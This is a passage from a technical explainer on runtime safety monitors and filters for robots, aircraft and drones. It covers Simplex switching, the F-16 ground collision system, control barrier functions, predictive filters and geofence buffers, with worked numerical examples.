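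Kim and colleagues compared the methods in simulations, including one in which a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. Under model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, and the planner was in control 55.3% of the time. Under gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and reached the goal, with the planner in control 87.5% of the time. A third method, which uses the backup manoeuvre to build a barrier function (a function of the state that limits each command), left the planner's commands unchanged only 28.8% of the time and also failed to reach the goal. On a simulated highway with a clear lane ahead, gatekeeper never intervened, while model predictive shielding made an unnecessary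 lane change. The results are averages over only five trials per scenario, but the proof about which states each method accepts doesn't depend on them.

Gatekeeper also has drawbacks. If the horizon is too short or the switching times are too far apart, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A longer search takes more computing, although testing all the switching times in parallel cut the average computing time in the hallway from 10.9 ms to 1.3 ms. Prediction is the harder problem, because halfway across the lane the cart cannot safely stop at once, so its safety depends on a forecast of the forklift's movements for the next second or two. The algorithm also has to simulate the planner itself. This is easy for the simple controllers in these tests, but simulating a learned planner that works from camera images would require forecasting the images too.

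### The F-16's ground collision system

Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the unconscious student's F-16 in May 2016, is a Simplex design in which the planner is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery by radio at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. A recorded voice in the cockpit also called out "altitude, altitude." The student did not respond to these warnings, and the system took control at 9,000 feet, about when the instructor made a third call.

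*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored map of the terrain. Its only backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The system projects the path of this manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path would meet the terrain plus a safety buffer. It releases the controls as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground. The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre over computing the best escape for each situation because engineers can verify it in advance and pilots recognise it from their training. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, so it can wait until only one of them still works.

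Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that pulled up too readily would be useless. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

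To decide what counts as a nuisance, the designers measured the time available, which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, began a recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers settled on a threshold of 1.5 s. An alert pilot would have pulled up before the time available fell below that, so a later activation doesn't count as a nuisance.

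Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. That result alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 in conditions like those tested. The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that it had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

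*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. Counts of saves cannot confirm that estimate because they leave out missed recoveries and false activations. The saves do show that a monitor can wait until very late and still take control in time, at least when the machine's behaviour is well understood and the hazard is stationary.

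A human can also act as the monitor and take control from the software. Two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California fly experimental autonomy software inside an envelope smaller than the aircraft's real capabilities (Castrejon quotes Hobbs, who calls this envelope a "sandbox"). If the software takes the aircraft outside the envelope, a human pilot takes over. The gap between the envelope and the aircraft's true limits has to be wide enough to give the pilot time to react, since people react much more slowly than computers.

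### Experiments with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues used Simplex with small neural networks controlling two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The monitor computed an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm, scaled so that the backup controller could recover from any state with an index below 1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

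This monitor checked the current state but did not predict the next one, so in principle a single bad command could have carried the pole beyond recovery before the switch. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they left out the prediction step because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was already cautious. The problem never arose in their tests.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. The monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s when it got closer, and stopped it at the closest range. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 0.1 s scan. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover weaved, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls, and it finished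 the course without a collision. The monitor and backup controller ran in a separate virtual machine without internet access, so an intruder who took over the network's software could not easily have reached them.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how far ahead a monitor has to look. Their wheeled robot, designed for deliveries on pavements, had to stay within 1 m of its path. The injected fault reversed the planner's steering. In 4,000 idealised simulations, it was enough to look one control step (0.05 s) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. On the real robot, following circular paths, the same setting failed badly:

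| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof behind the monitor used a simple model of the robot's motion that left out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. The real robot therefore took longer to respond than the model assumed. Making the monitor look further ahead compensated for this, but the safe setting of 15 steps came from trials, not a proof. Jäger and colleagues propose adding the missing effects to the model so that the proof covers them.

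They then replaced the faulty planner with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.41 m. The monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, not counting activations at the start and end of the route. Each decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within a 50 ms cycle. Three short runs are enough to show that the design works on a real robot, but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

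On a road vehicle, a monitor that brakes needlessly can be nearly as impractical as one that brakes late. Bansal and colleagues simulated a learned driving system that failed to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected system crashed in all ten runs, but a safety layer with its own verified obstacle detector prevented every crash by stopping the car. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the unprotected car completed the route every time. With the safety layer, it finished only once in ten runs because the layer could not distinguish between lanes.

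The proposed remedy is for the planner and the safety layer to exchange information. The safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, so for an obstacle in the next lane it only releases the throttle. With this change, the car finished seven of ten runs. The safety layer also reports the obstacle to the planner, which can propose a new route before the safety layer brakes. With this second change, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulation where the obstacle was in its lane.

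The second half of this remedy is easy to accept, because the safety layer still checks the new route and brakes if it is unsafe. The first half makes the safety layer less independent, because it now relies on the learned system's lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new kind of failure, since a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and they prove that the original guarantee holds as long as the lane estimate is correct. But if the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the new safety layer might not brake when the original would have. They concede that the risk is higher when both fail. In their test, a single neural network detected both obstacles and lanes, so one bad camera image could plausibly corrupt both.

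### Handing control back

A monitor also needs a rule for returning control. The simplest is to release the machine as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design. Suppose the cart is 0.50 m from the line at 1 m/s, and its planner keeps asking for full acceleration:

| Time | Distance to line | Speed | Switching distance | In control for the next 0.2 s |
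|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.58 m | Brakes |
| 0.2 s | 0.34 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | Planner |
| 0.4 s | 0.20 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.43 m | Brakes |
| 0.6 s | 0.08 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.19 m | Brakes |
| 0.8 s | 0.04 m | 0 m/s | 0.03 m | Planner |
| 1.0 s | 0.02 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.10 m | Brakes |
| 1.2 s | 0.01 m | 0 m/s | 0.03 m | Brakes |

The cart never crosses the line, but it lurches towards it. This motion, called chattering, wears out the actuators on a real machine, may shake the load loose, and would alarm anyone standing nearby.

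The usual fix is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the cart's monitor released the brakes only when the distance exceeded the switching distance by 0.3 m, the cart would brake once, stop 0.25 m from the line and stay there. The pendulum's monitor used hysteresis, taking control when the instability index reached 1 and returning it only when the index had fallen below 0.1. Hysteresis isn't always needed. In simulations of the delivery robot, changing the return threshold made no systematic difference, because the region where control returned lay well inside the safe region.

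Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup controller more weight as the machine nears a limit. The motion is smoother, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the blend is harder to prove safe, since the two commands can cancel. If the planner steers left around a post and the backup controller steers right, the averaged command sends the machine straight into the post.

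Switching between several backup controllers can also cause problems. The delivery robot had a slow backup controller that could recover from more states and a fast one that returned it to its path sooner. To prevent chattering, the monitor could switch only to a faster backup controller during a recovery. Even so, all three violations at a look-ahead of 10 steps occurred when both controllers were in use, and Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switches directly to the fast controller.

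A latched design keeps the backup controller in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS requires a flight path clear of the ground, while the rover required a human operator to acknowledge each emergency stop. Latching stops the chattering, but the machine needs a way to start moving again. The cart that halts 0.25 m from the line will stay there until the monitor accepts a command to reverse or somebody moves it.

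A release condition based only on the machine's position and speed also ignores why the planner failed. If the planner's steering is still reversed, it will drive the robot off the path as soon as it regains control, forcing the monitor to intervene again. Unlike an unconscious pilot, who may wake up, a planner with a persistent fault does not recover with time. It would therefore be sensible for the monitor to count its interventions as well and, after several in a short time, keep the machine stopped until a person has found the cause.

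## How does a filter correct a single unsafe command?

A safety filter can correct a planner's unsafe command while keeping as much of it as the limits allow. A monitor that switches controllers discards the whole command, even when a small change would have made it safe.

The simplest correction is clamping, which replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. With the cart's limits of 2 m/s² for braking and 1 m/s² for acceleration, the clamp computes

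u = max(−2, min(1, u_plan))

where u_plan is the acceleration that the planner requests, counted as positive towards the line. A request for 3 m/s² becomes 1, and a request for −0.5 passes unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping. Smooth clamping replaces the sharp corners with a curve that flattens out near the limits, because some methods need a function whose slope never jumps.

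Clamping protects the motor and the brake, but it doesn't keep the cart from crossing the line. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the line at 1 m/s and the planner requests +1 m/s². That is within range, so the clamp passes it. One control cycle (0.2 s) later, the cart is 0.28 m from the line at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.36 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully at that point, it stops 0.08 m past the line, although every command was within range. The permitted range has to depend on the cart's position and speed to prevent this.

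### From leftover room to a limit on acceleration

The filter starts from a function of the state,

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the line, v the speed towards it and a the braking rate. For the cart, h is the room that would be left over if it braked fully from this moment. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, braking takes 0.25 m, so h is 0.25 m. The states with h ≥ 0 are the cart's safe set, and the filter's job is to keep h from falling below zero.

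*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the set's edge (ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes). This rule is hard for a filter to use directly, because the edge has no width and the rule doesn't restrict the machine until it is on the edge. Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is safe but much too strict. The cart would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the line, even from 30 m away.

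A control barrier function is a compromise between the two. It allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as h gets smaller:

ḣ ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the decay rate γ, which must be positive. The general theory allows any increasing function of h that equals zero when h is zero, but engineers often use this linear one, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

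For the cart, d falls at rate v, and v changes at rate u. Therefore

ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

and the condition, solved for u while the cart is moving towards the line, becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With a decay rate of 2 per second, the cart at 0.5 m and 1 m/s may accelerate at no more than 2 × (2 × 0.25/1 − 1) = −1 m/s², so it has to brake. The condition lets h fall by at most 0.5 m per second. Holding the speed would make h fall by 1 m per second, and the requested acceleration would make it fall by 1.5 m per second. The filter therefore replaces the requested +1 m/s² with −1 m/s².

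With a decay rate of 4, the same formula gives 2 × (4 × 0.25/1 − 1) = 0, so the cart may hold its speed for now.

### Choosing the nearest permitted command

The cart's command is a single number, so the filter only has to lower it to the limit. A robot arm with six joints usually has infinitely many permitted commands, and the filter selects the one nearest to the planner's:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh and u within the actuators' range

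This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a squared distance and each condition is a linear inequality in u. The conditions are linear for machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, which covers most robots and vehicles in this literature. Each barrier condition divides the space of commands along a flat boundary. The filter leaves a command on the permitted side unchanged and moves any other command to the nearest point on the boundary, unless another limit interferes. Computers solve such problems quickly, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) points out that the solution is unique. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the approach on cruise control and lane keeping.

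The engineer partly decides which safe command counts as nearest. If a vehicle can avoid a barrier by steering or by braking, the nearest command depends on how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, so the program needs a weight for each.

The decay rate is the other decision. The table shows what it does to the cart:

| Decay rate (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration at 0.5 m and 1 m/s | Distance at which a cart holding 2 m/s must start to slow |
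|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| 2 | −1 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 m |
| 6 | +1 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| 10 | +1 m/s² (the motor's limit) | 1.2 m |

A low rate makes the filter act early and gently. At 2 per second, a cart whose planner keeps commanding 2 m/s begins to slow 2.0 m from the line, and its braking gradually rises to a peak of about 1.5 m/s². At 10 per second, the filter doesn't intervene until the cart is 1.2 m from the line, but the braking then nears its limit within about 0.3 s. As the rate grows, the filter behaves more like a monitor that switches to full braking at the edge. An engineer might pick a low rate for a cart with a tall, loose load and a higher one where floor space is short.

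### When the brakes cannot deliver what the condition demands

This works only if h describes a set that the machine can stay inside. If h is just the distance to the limit, h = d, with no allowance for braking distance, then ḣ = −v. That expression doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

High-order barrier functions get round this by applying the condition twice, with two decay rates. The first application requires v ≤ γ₁d. The second limits how fast the margin γ₁d − v may shrink, which gives

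u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v

If both rates are 2 per second and the cart is 1.0 m from the line, approaching at 2 m/s, the formula requires an acceleration of at most 4 − 8 = −4 m/s². The brakes can produce only −2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would still stop the cart at the line.

Raising γ₂ doesn't help, because the margin it multiplies is zero in this state. Lowering γ₁ to 1 does help, because the cart then never has to brake harder than its speed times 1 per second, which is 2 m/s² at top speed. However, this also limits the cart's speed to v ≤ d. At 0.5 m from the line, it may travel at no more than 0.5 m/s, although the safe set would allow 1.4 m/s.

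Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, turn this kind of reasoning into a test that engineers can run before the machine operates. The test applies to machines with linear equations of motion and limits that are linear in the state. When the limits fit a certain pattern, the method lists the inequalities that a state must satisfy for the filter to have a solution. A second calculation checks whether the whole operating region satisfies them and, if possible, chooses final decay rates (γ₂ for the cart) so that it does. The test also covers several limits at once, which can conflict with one another as well as with what the actuators can do.

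With h = d − v²/(2a), the cart never has this problem, because full braking makes ḣ exactly zero, which satisfies the condition as long as h is not negative. But that formula was easy to find only because the cart has two state variables and one obviously best manoeuvre. For most machines, somebody has to compute the safe set, and there are three main ways to do it.

### Computing the largest safe set

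The largest safe set that a machine can have is its viability kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the kernel by giving each state x a value V(x), which is the smallest margin the machine would ever have if it acted as well as possible from then on. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

where g(x) is the margin at this moment, such as the cart's distance to the line. A computer can lay a grid over the possible states, start with V = g, and repeat the update until the values settle. The kernel consists of the states where V is zero or more. For a cart moving towards the line, the answer is V = d − v²/4, so the cart's h already covers the whole kernel.

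If the model of the machine is right, no other method can permit more states than this one. The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the cart, with two variables, needs 10,000 grid points. A racing-car model with six variables needs 10¹², and an aircraft model with eight needs 10¹⁶.

Neural networks can approximate V for machines with tens or even hundreds of variables, but the approximation may be positive in a state where the true value is negative. Oh and colleagues trained such a network in a racing simulator and used it in a barrier condition. In a study with 83 participants, this filter was at least as robust as one that took over completely at the last moment, and drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with it. The result is good evidence for gradual correction, but it does not prove that the learned safe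 set is correct.

### Searching for a way out in every cycle

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe command in each cycle instead of computing the safe set in advance. It looks for a sequence of future commands that keeps all predicted states within the limits and brings the last one into a small set already known to be safe, called the terminal set. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first command is as close as possible to the planner's. The filter applies only that first command and then repeats the search.

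The cart's terminal set could be all states in which it is standing still short of the line. If the cart is 0.5 m from the line and moving at 1 m/s, such a filter would reduce the planner's commanded acceleration from +1 m/s² to about +0.4 m/s², the most that still lets the cart stop in time if it brakes fully from the next cycle. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, the monitors described above, make a similar prediction, but they test one fixed backup manoeuvre and do not search for a better one.

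If the search succeeds once, it can succeed in every later cycle, because the machine can always follow the rest of the previous sequence and then stay in the terminal set. This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and the computer finishes each search on time. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested this kind of filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 0.8 m wide. The filter ran 80 times a second, so it had 12.5 ms to plan each 60-step sequence, which covered the next 0.75 s. It kept the car on the track while a person deliberately swerved towards the wall, and later while a neural network was learning to race.

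The theory applies only loosely to that experiment. Tearle and colleagues softened the track and terminal limits so that the search would always return an answer, even if that answer had to violate them. Their proof for the terminal set also holds only where the track's curvature is constant. They judged this adequate in practice because the car handled the changes in curvature between segments.

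### Building the barrier from a backup manoeuvre

The third approach predicts how close the machine would come to a limit if a backup controller, such as full braking, took over now. The backup barrier function is the smallest margin along that predicted path, including the margin by which the path ends inside a terminal set. For the cart with full braking as its backup, this is again d − v²/4. The quadratic program then finds the command nearest to the planner's that keeps this margin from shrinking too fast. Unlike a Simplex monitor, the filter uses the backup controller only for prediction, and the machine may never carry out the backup manoeuvre.

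The resulting safe set respects the actuators' limits by construction, because the backup controller can keep the machine inside the set from any state in it. A weaker backup manoeuvre gives a smaller set. If the cart's backup braked at 1 m/s², the filter would reserve 0.5 m for stopping from 1 m/s, twice the distance the cart needs. Kim and colleagues note that a longer prediction enlarges the set, while a prediction of zero length leaves only the terminal set.

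The filter simulates a single path per cycle, which takes much less computation than a grid over all states. But it must also calculate how that path would shift if the present state were slightly different. For a machine with n state variables, this takes n² more numbers at each point of the path, or 4 for the cart and 64 for the eight-variable aircraft model.

### A test on an F-16

In September 2024, a filter of this third type flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights, in which a human pilot stood in for an untrusted planner and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

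To avoid computing those 64 extra numbers, the team dropped the quadratic program and blended the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

When the aircraft is far from a limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup controller has full control. For the cart, with β = 4 per metre and h = 0.25 m, λ would be 0.37 and the planner's command of +1 m/s² would become 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × (−2), or about −0.1 m/s². Jäger and colleagues warned that two blended commands can cancel each other. That can happen here too, but the safety proof relies on the pilot's share falling to zero as h reaches zero, at which point the backup manoeuvre still works.

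In one test, the aircraft started just below 21,000 feet, with a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the altitude stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control, since λ never reached 1. In another test, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the border of a closed airspace, and the pilot then commanded rolls towards the border for about 25 s without crossing it. A final ten-minute flight combined the border, the floor and a limit on g-forces. The pilot repeatedly tried to break these limits, but the aircraft never crossed the border or went below the floor.

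Singletary and colleagues set a g-force limit of 0.2 to 4 g and enforced it by clamping the command, but the measured force went outside this range by fractions of a g. Clamping would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as the model assumed, with a simple lag and no overshoot. The real response was more complicated. They suggest adding a margin to the clamp, or treating the g-force as a state to protect and using a better model of the actuators.

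The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, because λ rose and fell as control shifted between the pilot and the backup controller. Giving the pilot less authority near the limit would have reduced this, but the team decided against it. Fourteen planned tests against stationary limits show that the method works on a full-size aircraft with a hostile operator, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

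### Gaps between checks

The barrier condition assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but the cart's filter acts only every 0.2 s. With a decay rate of 10, the filter passes the request for +1 m/s² at 0.5 m, and by the next check the cart can no longer stop in time and overshoots by 0.08 m, as it does with the clamp. A lower decay rate doesn't remove the problem entirely. When the cart is stationary, ḣ is zero whatever the command, so the condition permits any acceleration. From 0.01 m away, one cycle at 1 m/s² would carry the cart over the line.

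The usual remedy is to state the condition for the next check instead of for this instant:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now), with α between 0 and 1

Oh and colleagues use this discrete-time form. With α = 1, the filter requires only that the cart still be in the safe set at the next check, so at 0.5 m and 1 m/s it permits acceleration of up to about 0.4 m/s². With α = 0.4, which corresponds to a decay rate of 2 over a 0.2 s cycle, it requires braking at 0.9 m/s² or more. However, the condition is generally no longer linear in the command, so on a complicated machine the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

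Backup barrier functions have a second gap. A computer checks the predicted path only at separate points, so the path could leave the constraint set between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most purposes, and where it isn't, engineers can space the points more closely or tighten the limits to allow for movement between them.

### Errors in the model

Suppose a wet floor cuts the cart's braking from 2 to 1 m/s², but the filter still assumes 2. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, the filter computes 0.25 m of leftover room when there is none. With a decay rate of 4, it lets the cart hold its speed for another cycle, and the cart stops 0.2 m past the line. With a rate of 2, it brakes at once and the cart stops exactly at the line, but only by coincidence with these numbers.

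The condition can correct an error that pushes the machine out of the safe set, but only if the actuators have strength to spare. Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition requires h to rise, and Ames and colleagues' 2019 paper proves that this draws the machine back. When the cart is 0.28 m from the line at 1.2 m/s, h is −0.08 m, and with a rate of 2 the condition requires braking at about 2.3 m/s², which is more than the cart can manage even on a dry floor.

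*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a machine subject to disturbances stays inside a set somewhat larger than the intended one. An engineer who can bound the disturbance can then set a stricter limit, so that the larger set extends only to the actual limit.

The most direct remedy is to use the worst-case braking in h. With a = 1, the cart at 0.5 m and 1 m/s has h = 0 and must brake as hard as the wet floor allows. At 2 m/s, it must start slowing at 3.0 m instead of 2.0 m, even when the floor is dry. All of these remedies assume that the measured distance and speed are correct, and false readings need separate treatment.

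### Getting stuck

Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that bad things never happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. A barrier condition covers only safety, so a robot that stops forever in front of a pillar satisfies it.

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that this can happen in very simple settings. A simulated robot moved on a flat plane towards a goal, with one round obstacle in the way. The quadratic program treated reaching the goal as a preference and avoiding the obstacle as a hard limit. Some paths ended on the side of the obstacle facing away from the goal and stayed there, including one that started well away from it. At the resting point, the way to the goal led straight into the obstacle, so the barrier condition cancelled the motion.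 The goal function also pulled much more strongly sideways than forwards, so the robot returned to the same point after a small nudge to one side.

Reis and colleagues added a condition that rotates the goal function as the robot nears the obstacle, and every path in their simulations then reached the goal. Their proof covers machines that can be pushed directly in every direction of their state space. It doesn't cover the cart, because the motor changes the cart's position only indirectly, by changing its speed.

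Systems that put a filter behind a separate planner more commonly leave progress toward the goal to the planner. Oh and colleagues describe planners that predict the filter's corrections and choose routes that rarely need them. This division keeps the filter simple enough to verify, but a planner that ignores the corrections can keep steering the machine toward the same obstacle indefinitely.

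## How is a machine kept out of forbidden zones?

A forbidden zone is a limit on position. The cart's line is the simplest case, because only one distance matters. Real zones have corners, floors and ceilings, and some move. But once software can compute the machine's distance from the border, the monitors and filters described above can treat that border like any other limit.

A keep-in zone is a region that the machine must not leave, such as the field a drone is surveying. A keep-out zone, or exclusion zone, is one it must not enter. When the border exists only as coordinates, engineers call it a geofence. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021) distinguish static from dynamic geofences in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Static fences come from a database, while software draws dynamic ones during operation, for example as a sphere around another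 drone. The separation distance around a person in a robot cell is also a dynamic keep-out zone.

### Checking a position against a border

A circular zone takes the least computation to check. The machine is inside if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. But circles fit most things badly. For example, a circle around a building 100 m long and 10 m wide covers nearly eight times the building's area.

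A polygon can closely match the shape of a forbidden zone, and software usually checks whether a machine is inside it by ray casting. The software draws a ray from the machine's position in any direction and counts how many edges the ray crosses. If the count is odd, the machine is inside. Take an L-shaped zone with corners at (0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 20), (20, 20), (20, 40) and (0, 40). A ray running right from (10, 30) crosses one edge, at x = 20, so that point is inside. From (30, 30) the ray crosses none, and from (−10, 30) it crosses two, so both points are outside. For an aircraft, the software also compares the altitude with the zone's floor and ceiling.

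This method is simple, but it is hard to prove correct in every case. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* how NASA checked the software for its Safeguard system. A theorem prover confirmed many of the component functions, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge. These proofs assumed exact numbers, but computers round, so the team also ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Where the code and specification disagreed about a point, the team checked that it lay very close to an edge, where a buffer would absorb the error.

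The speed of the check also matters. Vagal and colleagues found that checking for a violation took about 0.27 s on average on a drone that cost less than $500, compared with 0.006 s in a simulator. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 4 m in 0.27 s.

### How wide the buffer has to be

The enforced border has to lie on the machine's side of the drawn one. A keep-in zone therefore shrinks and a keep-out zone grows, by at least

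position error + speed × delay + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed towards the border and a the braking rate.

The distance a drone needs to stop from 15 m/s depends heavily on the drone. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) flew a racing drone at a virtual wall at 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall and came no closer than 1.7 m. That works out to a deceleration of about 31 m/s², more than three times the acceleration due to gravity. Their filter ran 400 times a second, so the delay was about 0.003 s.

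An ordinary drone brakes by leaning back. If it holds its height, its braking rate is g × tan(lean angle), ignoring air resistance, so a lean of 30° gives 5.7 m/s². If the drone also has the slow geofence check, the worst delay is two check times, because the drone may reach the buffer just after one position reading, then wait one check time for the next reading and another 0.54 s for its result. The 5 m position error is an assumption for satellite navigation under an open sky.

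| Part of the buffer at 15 m/s | Racing drone | Ordinary drone, slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Position error (assumed) | 5 m | 5 m |
| Distance during the delay | 0.04 m | 8.1 m |
| Braking distance | 3.6 m | 19.9 m |
| Buffer | 8.6 m | 33.0 m |

In a field 100 m wide, the ordinary drone would have only a 34 m strip to fly in at full speed. At half the speed its buffer falls to 14 m, so it makes sense to let the buffer vary with speed. The enforced fence then depends on the drone's speed as well as its position. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* that engineers can define a geofence over the vehicle's whole state, not just its coordinates.

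The direction of travel also matters, but its effect depends on the machine. If the cart drives at 2 m/s at an angle of 30° to its line, it brakes along its direction of travel, so it rolls 1.0 m and ends up 0.5 m closer to the line. Using only its 1 m/s speed toward the line in the formula would give 0.25 m, which is too little. A drone can lean straight away from the border and put all its braking into that direction.

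If a zone is moving, the buffer must also include the zone's speed multiplied by the time the machine takes to react and stop. The ordinary drone needs about 3.2 s, and a helicopter flying towards it at 40 m/s covers 128 m in that time, so the buffer grows to about 160 m. The drone also has to move aside or land, because the zone keeps approaching after the drone stops.

Aircraft with fixed wings can't stop at all, so they need room to turn. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to verify a circular keep-in zone with a warning ring inside its border. When the aircraft enters the ring, a trusted controller turns it and flies it back towards the centre. The ring has to be at least

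speed × time between checks + 2 × turning radius

wide. At 15 m/s, with a check every 0.2 s and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the radius is 30 m and the ring 63 m. The region inside the ring also needs a minimum size, because an aircraft whose turning circle contains the centre never points straight at it. The proof treats the planner as a black box, and it shows the designer how often the sensors have to report.

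### Hovering, blending and cutting the power

The simplest enforcer discards any command that would take a drone across the border and makes it hover instead. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno tested such an enforcer on a small indoor drone. A person with a game controller stood in for the unpredictable planner, and six cameras tracked the drone's position. The enforcer acted when the drone's distance to any side of the rectangular border fell to its stopping distance plus the distance it could travel in one control period.

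Their enforcer ran on a general-purpose logic solver, and nobody could guarantee how long the solver would take. The team therefore added a second piece of verified code that commanded a hover just before each deadline if no answer had arrived. The solver sometimes ran late during the experiments, and the hover command kept the drone inside the fence. A late answer is based on an old position, so the designer also has to decide whether to use it or discard it.

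Hovering at the border is abrupt, and it can leave the drone stuck there. The racing drone's filter blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead, as Singletary and colleagues later did on the F-16. The pilot's share is

1 − e^(−βh/v)

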